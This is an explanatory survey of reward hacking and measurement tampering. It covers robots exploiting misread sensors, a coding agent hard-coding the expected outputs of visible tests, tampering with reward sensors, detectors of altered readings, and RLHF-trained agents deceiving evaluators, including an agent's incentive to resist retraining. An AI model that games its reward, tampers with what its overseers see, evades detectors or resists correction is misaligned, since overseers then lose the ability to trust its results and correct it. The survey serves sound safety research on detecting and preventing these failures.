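Bayes' rule updates can fail in the same way as the repeated digs, because they treat each detection as new evidence. This was correct in the floor-plan tests, where the simulator drew each sensor error independently, but a real camera might mistake the same shadow for an obstacle each time the robot passes. With a sensor that detects 90% of obstacles and gives false alarms in 10% of empty cells, a belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.9 after one detection and to 0.999 after three, even if all three come from the same shadow.

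## How training exploits a misread sensor

Repeated errors like the misread shadow do more damage in a reward program because the robot learns to cause them. Training can make a misread failure more common even if the program gives successes a higher score.

### How training reweights outcomes

Designers often start from a policy that already works some of the time and add a penalty for moving away from it. Let π₀ be the initial policy, τ a trajectory, r(τ) its score and β the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

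average r(τ) − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trajectories of the new policy. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes less similar.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another brings no gain. The quantity r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must therefore be the same for every trajectory, which gives

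π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / M,

where M is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus the initial policy with each trajectory reweighted by e^(r/β).

Say a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In 15% of its attempts it succeeds, in another 15% it opens the wrong drawer, and in the remaining 70% it achieves little. With β = 0.5, the reweighting looks like this:

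| Outcome | Share before | Score r | e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 27% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 42% |

The success rate has doubled, and the rate of wrong drawers has nearly doubled too. Both gained at the expense of the other failures.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. It shows that under weak optimisation (a large β), a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average for everything else. In the example, opening the wrong drawer scores 0.75 and everything else averages 0.31, so opening the wrong drawer becomes more common, even though successes score higher. For a given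 β, the change is close to zero if the initial policy almost never shows the behaviour.

Under stronger optimisation, it matters which outcome has the highest scores. The next table gives the shares of successes and wrong drawers as β falls, first with the scores above and then with the two top scores exchanged:

| β | Success 0.80, wrong drawer 0.75 | Success 0.75, wrong drawer 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
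| Before training | 15% and 15% | 15% and 15% |
| 0.5 | 30% and 27% | 27% and 30% |
| 0.1 | 62% and 37% | 37% and 62% |
| 0.01 | 99% and 1% | 1% and 99% |

With the original scores, the robot opens the wrong drawer more often at first and then stops doing so. With the exchanged scores, success rises from 15% to 37% at β = 0.1 before it collapses. A designer who stopped at β = 0.1 might well be satisfied, even though the robot would be opening the wrong drawer in most attempts.

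### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The numbers in the example are close to those that *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured in a simulated robot. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

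The robot's policy was a neural network that had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it further for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using one of several rewards:

- Robometer, a model that receives eight images of an attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability of success.
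- RoboReward-8B, a second model of this kind, which rates attempts on a scale from 1 to 5.
- The simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer was open. This control has no sensor in it, because it reads the true state.

The policy, the training method and the number of attempts were the same in each case. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
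|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator state | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. These runs ended with 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control runs (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Three more runs with each of the two rewards gave a similar result. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the increase.

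The same thing happened when training started from a second policy, which had already had some training on both reward models. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned useless attempts into purposeful movement, either successful or directed at the wrong object, as the formula predicts.

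The main training method limits the size of each update instead of applying the formula's penalty, so the formula is only an approximation. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial attempts by e^(r/β), choosing β to match the rise in score during training. The reweighting predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Across all eight Robometer runs, the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively. Reweighting only changes how often the initial behaviours occur, so it can't account for new behaviours that training produces.

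The researchers also ran policies trained in simulation on a physical robot arm, with a matching cabinet and no further training. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with rewards | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on simulator state | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The 95% interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

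A simpler experiment produced the collapse in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The trainable part of the policy only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, which the rest of the network turned into movements. One training method concentrated on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. In its first run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. In its second, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53, and successes fell from 10 to 4.

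Training can also fail without success rising first. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task because the model often signaled success too early.

### Why the usual checks passed

A designer normally checks whether the reward model separates successes from failures, then whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

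The usual measure of separation is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's figure was 0.85. But when successes are compared only with wrong-object failures, the figure is 0.54, barely better than chance.

The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures were rare. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, against which Robometer scored 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average

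(72/424) × 0.54 + (352/424) × 0.91 = 0.85.

Even a model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would score about 0.76 overall. A designer might accept such a model, but strong optimisation against it would teach the robot to open the wrong drawer every time.

The two drawers look different in the images, so the error came from the model's labelling, not from aliasing. When the researchers rescored the same images with the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell close to zero, so Robometer did respond to the kind of task. When they changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It apparently detected that a drawer had opened but did not match it to the drawer named in the instruction.

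The second check passed because training on the reward made the robot open the middle drawer more often. A falling success rate would have been a warning, but success starts to fall only when optimisation is strong enough for the highest scores to dominate.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only attempts by the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that a designer can run before training:

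1. Run the initial policy once on the test set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

Training should make a type of failure more common if it scores higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the average over all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts an average of 0.32, which correctly predicts that wrong-object failures increase.

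In the second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. If it came to choose the decoy's position more often, it would stack the decoy in attempts where it would otherwise have stacked the target.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and these rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on the simulator's record of correct stacks eliminated wrong stacks.

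With the two cubes swapped, wrong stacks received an average reward of 0.52 and right ones 0.73, and Robometer training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. A designer who compared the wrong stacks' average with the average over all attempts, 0.34, would have wrongly expected wrong stacks to increase. In a third placement, where the decoy was sometimes blue, there were no wrong stacks after training, as predicted.

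The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, including two on the repair described below. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training and two afterwards. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the attempts by watching the videos, which is feasible for one pass.

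The designer must think of the failure in advance, because someone must define "wrong object" before labelling it. The initial policy must also produce the failure often enough to give a reliable average score. If the robot arm has never pressed on the weight pad, there are no such attempts to score, but training may still produce this behaviour. The condition is also exact only for weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, a failure with a low average score can still become more common if a few of its attempts receive very high scores.

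### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

The repair in *CriticHack* removes the reward for moving an object the instruction does not name. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state at the eight moments when it took images. It puts every unnamed object back where it started, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show all the drawers in their original positions.

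On the initial drawer attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase, and training confirmed it:

- On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record.
- On the stacking task, in the placement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.
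- On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Success was about the same.

Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld nearly all the deserved rewards. Optimising more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

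The repair needs a simulator that tracks every object's position during training, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. With those positions, a designer could often define the reward directly on the true state, as in the control. The repair is more useful when success is hard to define but easy to recognise in an image. With the repair, the reward also doesn't account for side effects. A robot that opens both drawers gets full credit, because the program closes the upper one before scoring. For the bin, the equivalent would be to return the arm and any loose tools to their starting positions in the simulator before reading the pad.

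### Test results as readings

Programmers often train coding agents on tasks where the reward comes from automated tests. The state is whether the program works, and the reading is a list of passed and failed tests. Two programs that pass the same tests produce the same reading, even if one is broken.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined these readings in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real software projects. Each task gives the agent a project's code and a problem report. The agent writes a code change, called a patch, and gets a reward of 1 if the patch passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The tests come from the developers' own solution. The makers of such collections check that this solution passes and that the original code fails, but not whether other correct solutions pass.

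In the audit, two language models judged every requirement in the tests that a patch must newly pass. If either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, each model wrote an alternative patch that followed the problem report and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct patch, though language models still made the final judgement of what counted as correct. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspected requirements without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 went beyond what the agent could have known.

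One report, for example, called for a warning when users passed data to a function in an outdated way. It did not specify the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact text. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had not been shown.

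Such errors affect training only if some attempts at the same task pass and others fail, because the model learns from differences in reward between those attempts. Among tasks that the initial model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct patches, but these tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. The common practice of dropping tasks that a model never solves therefore removes mostly harmless errors.

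To measure the effect, the researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The original and audited sets matched in difficulty. The scores are the percentage of attempts that solved tasks from other projects:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
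| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests against false positives | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks rather than the original ones gave an advantage of 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. Part of the advantage may come from the new tasks that replaced flawed ones, since the experiment did not separate the effect of adding new tasks from the effect of removing flawed ones.

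False positives were also common. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests, at least 26% broke something that had worked before, and another 37% were unclear. The extra tests caught about a quarter of these errors. They lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points, but the model hardly adapted. In two comparisons, it passed the extra tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them. A drop in broken patches would not have shown up in the benchmark scores, because the benchmarks' tests accept such patches too.

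### When false positives take over

These false positives did not crowd out the correct patches, and the reweighting formula suggests why. A broken patch that passes gets the same reward of 1 as a correct one, so e^(r/β) multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. As the model passes more tests, both become more common, but their ratio stays the same.

An experiment on short Python programs supports this explanation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models with either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred others. In the first quarter of training with the original tests, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. Samples of 16 programs per task, taken before training, predicted fairly well which tasks would have the most false positives. After 400 steps, the models trained with the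 original tests were only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, and the analysis ruled out a difference of 1.5 points or more. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training larger ones for longer could give different results.

The ratio can shift if the misread behaviour is easier to learn than the task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic and built specific errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors only slowed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. The false positives had more varied effects:

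- When the program accepted any answer close to the right number, nearly all wrong answers were getting the reward by about step 50. Almost every attempt then scored 1, and learning stopped.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic. They improved, but less than with a correct checker.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Correct answers fell almost to zero.

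A low error rate at the start did not rule out collapse.

A program that generates many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score can exploit errors in the score without any training. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build large programs and showed them only some of the tests. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. Deliberate tricks were rare, but one agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program selected the table because its visible score was higher.

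## When the agent can change what the sensors report

The coding agent that stored the expected outputs in a table did not change the test files. With permission to edit them, it could have made every test pass without writing a compiler. Similarly, a robot arm that can reach the weight pad's calibration screw can make the pad show 401 grams when the bin is empty.

Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input of the reward function. A reward program relies on a certain relation between its readings and the features of the state that matter for the task. The designer allows for some variation in that relation, such as the change in the image from a head-mounted camera when the robot turns. The agent tampers if it pushes the relation outside the range the designer intended.

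This can be written as

o = O(s; θ),

where o is the reading, s contains the features that matter, such as the position of the box, and θ describes how those features show up in the reading, such as the calibration of the pad. The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing s. Tampering means moving θ outside the intended range. One hypothetical case is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

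An agent that exploits an existing error, such as the reward for a crushed box, does not change θ. The designer could have found this error before training by checking which states earn a reward, but the same check would not find an error that the agent creates later by recalibrating a pad.

### A picture in front of the camera

Some cases are hard to classify, such as a robot holding a photograph of a full bin in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state, which includes the photograph, has not changed. On this view, the photograph is another case of aliasing.

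Everitt and colleagues count using the photograph as tampering because they look only at the features that matter for the task. Their rough test is how the reading would change if someone changed such a feature. Moving the box out of the bin would have changed the image before the photograph was in place, but now it would not.

An arm that presses on the pad also fails this test, since the pad reads over 300 grams whether or not the box is in the bin. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the designer meant to allow the arm to touch the pad, and many designers won't have considered this. Researchers who build tampering detectors have the same difficulty. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), an essay from the team behind the benchmarks described below, reports that the team has found no precise definition for deciding whether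 a dataset has the right structure.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and a diamond. The agent's view covers only four cells, above and to the right of it. The reward program receives the same view and calculates the reward from the number of diamonds in the latest view of a goal area.

Two special cells alter the agent's view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible cells, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

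The grid contains only one real diamond. To get the highest reward, the agent fills its view with four fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

The fakes also hide the real rocks and diamond from the agent, which weakens its incentive to tamper as long as it needs to see them to earn later rewards. If the reward program has its own sensor, the agent can tamper with that sensor without obscuring its own view. For example, a robot that steers by camera but gets its reward from the pad can turn the pad's calibration screw and still steer as well as before.

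Sharing a sensor is not enough to prevent tampering. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own readings, including its reward, with anything it likes. Say the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step without the box and 1 with it, and believes with probability p that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most

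0.5p + (1 − p).

The agent will therefore use the box once p is above two thirds, and it can raise p by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a similar option on agents in training. The agents got extra rewards from event detectors while learning a gridworld task with a key and a door, and they solved it in all 20 training runs. When the researchers added an action that reset the detectors without penalty, only 4 of 20 runs succeeded. Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing actions at random, so a designer who looked only for an unusually frequent action would have missed the problem.

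### Rewards on the whole history

The program in the gridworld uses only the latest view, so it cannot distinguish a taped picture from a diamond. If it had the whole history of readings and actions, it could use the fact that the agent had just visited the fake-diamond cell four times.

Everitt and colleagues show that some reward function on histories always avoids the tampering problem, as long as there is a policy without random choices that reliably does the task. The argument is short:

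1. Take a policy that reliably does the task.
2. Because it makes no random choices, the history determines which action it would take at each step. The program can compare this with what the agent did.
3. Pay the agent at every step for as long as all its actions have matched, and never again after the first mismatch.
4. An agent that maximises this reward follows the policy, so it does the task and does not tamper.

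In the gridworld, the program would pay only if the agent moved one step up, then one step to the right, and then stopped.

This reward function does not depend on whether the diamond has reached the goal. It works like the reward for taking the right action in every state, and is impractical for the same reason. A designer who already knows the right policy can program the robot to follow it. Reinforcement learning is useful when the designer can recognise success but does not know the best way to achieve it. The assumption that a reliable policy exists may also be false, for example if the sensor readings do not indicate where the diamond is.

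A more practical reward would depend on both the result and whether the history shows a known form of tampering. For example, the agent could receive reward for diamonds in the goal area unless it had visited the fake-diamond cell. This does not protect against tampering that the designer has not thought of, and it requires a history that the agent cannot falsify.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) deals with that last requirement for agents that run commands on a computer. A separate program that the agent cannot reach signs a record of every command, every outgoing request and every attempt to open a forbidden file. A transcript is not good enough because the agent being graded writes it. A verifier without network access then checks the signed record against each requirement of the task, including requirements about how the agent did the work. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it has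 met them all.

The source of the record makes a large difference to how accurately loophole use can be detected. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which runs of language-model agents had actually used a loophole. Their method was right 96% of the time with records from the testing infrastructure, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcripts.

No history-based reward can help if the agent replaces the reward program itself, because the old program can then no longer withhold payment.

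### Rewards on the agent's beliefs

Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs as a defence against self-delusion, since a robot that has put a photograph in front of its camera may still know the bin is empty. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight. The owner is content, believing they are resting in the kitchen, and watching a film does not change this because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

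Hibbard gives a small example in which an agent of this kind has no reason to deceive itself. The world consists of three switches, and the agent can see two of them. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The switches change according to a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks it 1% of the time. The agent can also overwrite its readings with any values.

With genuine readings, the agent can always guess correctly, because the third switch copies the previous position of a switch the agent can see. If it overwrites the readings, it has to predict the switches from the rule alone, and the random errors accumulate. Its guess is right about 94% of the time after 10 steps and about 66% after 100, and eventually it does no better than chance. The false readings bring no extra reward, so the agent does best to leave its sensors alone.

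The result depends on the random errors, because in a perfectly predictable world an agent that had learned the rule would need no more readings and would lose nothing by overwriting them. Hibbard also acknowledges that examples prove nothing about a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some reward functions defined on the state of the agent's model directly favour self-delusion, so basing the reward on the model does not guarantee that the agent will avoid it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later defence of the proposal, accepts that errors in the model lead to errors in the reward.

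#### When retraining reverses the reward

A computer stores a belief state as a list of numbers, and the reward program has to interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose the states are "box in bin" and "box on table", and the program pays the first number in the list:

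| What the robot believes | Reward with the original model | Reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the box is in the bin | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% sure that the box is on the table | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After retraining, the robot gets the most reward by taking the box out of the bin, although neither the bin nor the reward program has changed. Tampering with the model could cause this change, but so could ordinary further training.

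How the agent responds to the retraining of its model depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a future model will lead it to act differently, it may have an incentive to prevent the retraining, because those later actions would be mistakes by the standards of its current model. It could also protect its goal by making sure the reward program changes along with the model.

Alternatively, the designer can build an agent that chooses each action as if its current model would also govern all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This agent will not resist retraining, but it will not protect its model from accidents either. If retraining changes the code, the reward will still be reversed until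 the designer adapts the reward program.

#### What beliefs leave out

Even with a stable model, the reward program has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If it wrongly classifies an unusual belief state as success, the agent can earn a reward by getting into that state. This would be an ordinary reward function error, though in a program that takes beliefs as input instead of images.

Beliefs also cannot contain information that the readings never revealed, such as the fact that something broke silently inside a closed box. The agent derives its beliefs from its past readings and actions, so a reward defined on that whole history can express any task that a reward defined on beliefs can.

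Another problem arises if the model learns only to predict future readings, because keeping track of things that will never affect those readings does not improve its predictions. The gridworld avoids this problem because the agent can clear its view at any time, so the diamond's real position may show up in a later reading. If nobody ever opens the boxes in the bin, a model might not represent their contents at all.

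The designer can reduce this problem by rewarding the robot only when success is clear. This gives the robot a reason to find out whether it succeeded, for example by shaking the box and listening for broken pieces.

### Training without later rewards

Tampering often takes preparation. Putting a photograph in front of a camera earns nothing at that moment, and an agent learns to do it because of the rewards that follow. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current action. To make the agent act sensibly over longer periods, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later, judging them without seeing what they led to.

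In one test of MONA, an agent in a gridworld was supposed to score with one block in view of a camera. An agent with ordinary training learned to obstruct the camera's view and then score twice. An agent trained with MONA scored once and did not obstruct the view. It had no incentive to, because later rewards did not count and the overseer would not have approved.

The method does not help when a single action can earn an undeserved reward, such as the arm pressing on the pad. It can also make agents less capable, because they do not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The agent also still has an incentive to make its actions look useful to the overseer, who may be misled.

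### Detecting altered readings

Another option is to let the agent act and then try to detect which successes are real. This is easier with several sensors, because an agent that tampers with one may overlook another. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test how well this works with language models.

In the best-known dataset, each example is a short Python program about a diamond in a vault. Some lines of code act as a protector and others as a robber. At the end, the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements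 then indicate that the diamond is still there.

Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements are right. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes do not. The detector has no access to the truth about the untrusted examples. Its score, like Robometer's, is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one.

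| Dataset | Measurements | How a fake positive arises | Results in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties | Code substitutes similar objects or overwrites the reporting functions | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor on whether an AI made a profit | The AI in the story forges the evidence | The best technique did well but was far from perfect |
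| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | An unrelated instruction adds the same features | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | A wrong function passes all the tests | No technique gave a significant improvement |

The last dataset does not contain tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. One of its fake positives is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one. It passes because both tests add a number to itself. Nobody altered the tests, which were inadequate from the start.

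#### Learning from failed attempts

The best technique on the stories looks for traces of failed tampering. It has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements for every example.
2. Collect the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, for instance because the vault seems to contain something shiny but not hard. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered with only some of the measurements.
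3. Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish these examples from trusted ones.
4. Apply the classifier to the examples in which all measurements are positive, and flag those that resemble the failed attempts.

The idea is that the model must represent tampering internally to predict the measurements, and that this representation is similar whether or not the attempt fully succeeds. In the original experiments, the technique scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. The text and function datasets have no examples in which a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider seriously unrealistic.

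In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the first two datasets and got higher scores, 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the difference comes from random variation in training the underlying model, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

An agent that never failed at tampering would leave no such evidence. Daniels and colleagues developed a method, ACE, that does not need it. ACE trains two classifiers to label the trusted examples correctly. In those examples, the measurements are positive exactly when the diamond is in the vault, so a classifier could fit the labels by learning either one. ACE then takes the untrusted examples, without their measurements, finds those on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more strongly on them. Ideally,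 one classifier ends up tracking the measurements and the other the diamond.

On the diamonds, ACE came within one percentage point of the technique that uses failed attempts. On the stories, it did worse than that technique but much better than the simple baselines. To use ACE, the designer has to estimate the minimum share of examples on which the two classifiers should disagree. The classifiers may also end up disagreeing about an irrelevant feature.

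A related approach looks for any unusual internal activity, without assuming there are several sensors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that its reliability varied greatly. The best detectors were perfect on simple arithmetic with both language models tested, but on population questions the best detector scored 0.987 with one model and only 0.581 with the other.

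#### Training against the detector

A designer could also reduce the reward during training whenever a detector finds tampering. The agent would then learn to avoid whatever the detector recognises, so it might tamper less or just tamper less obviously.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed detector would keep recognising tampering by a capable AI. In the discussion of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, one of the benchmark researchers hoped that such an AI would represent tampering very differently from honest work, so the detector could still recognise it. A critic replied that if tampering was the best strategy before the detector ruled it out, the best remaining strategy would probably have most of the same effects but fall just outside the detector's definition of tampering. The critic added that the agent would have an incentive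 not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and honest work.

The benchmarks cannot settle this disagreement because their fake positives come from hand-written templates and prompts, not from an agent rewarded for getting past the detector.

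## When people judge behaviour they only partly see

A designer who does not trust a program to recognise success can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour. But people also rely on readings, such as video clips and logs, so an agent trained on their judgements can learn to produce readings that people misinterpret.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a person sees two short clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains the choices, and the agent trains on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

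The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth and improved their readings. They could do this because someone had noticed the mistake.

The hand is a case of aliasing, like the arm that presses on the weight pad. But a threshold of 300 grams gives the same result for every reading above 300, whereas a person guesses what state produced an image, and the guess depends on what they expect the robot to do.

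### What the standard procedure optimises

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this guess into a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. The agent sees the full state, but the evaluator does not. The model describes each judgement as follows:

1. The agent produces a trajectory τ. Its intended return is G(τ), which the evaluator would like to be high.
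2. The evaluator sees only the readings, O(τ).
3. From readings o, the evaluator forms a belief B(τ' | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory τ' that might have produced them.
4. The evaluator values the readings at the expected return under this belief, V(o) = Σ B(τ' | o) G(τ'), summed over all τ'.
5. The evaluator prefers readings o₁ to o₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(V(o₁) − V(o₂))).

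The number β measures how consistent the choices are. Researchers call an evaluator who chooses according to this formula Boltzmann-rational. EARS, the method that learns weights from imagined trajectories, uses the same formula with β = 1 and with returns in place of estimates.

The standard learning procedure leaves out the belief. It assumes that the evaluator saw the trajectories themselves, and it looks for a return function Ĝ that explains the choices on that assumption. With enough data, it knows how often the evaluator prefers each trajectory to each other one. Every difference in value gives a different probability, so the fit is perfect only if

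Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂) = V(O(τ₁)) − V(O(τ₂))

for every pair. Ĝ(τ) is therefore V(O(τ)) plus a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking of policies. Training on Ĝ pushes the agent towards trajectories that look good to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the choices without a separate reward model.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and an empty hand 0. When the hand hides the object, the evaluators think there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding it, so the learned reward is 0.8 whether or not the hand is empty. If the robot grasps from the side, in full view, it gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A robot that succeeds half the time averages 0.5, so it gets more reward by blocking the camera's view of the object with an empty hand.

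### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any trajectory, the evaluator's estimate can be too high or too low. The overestimate is

E⁺(τ) = max(0, V(O(τ)) − G(τ)),

and the underestimate is

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − V(O(τ))).

Averaging these over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's average overestimate and underestimate. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

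- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if both its average overestimate and its average estimated return are higher than the reference policy's. It looks better partly because the evaluator is more wrong about it.
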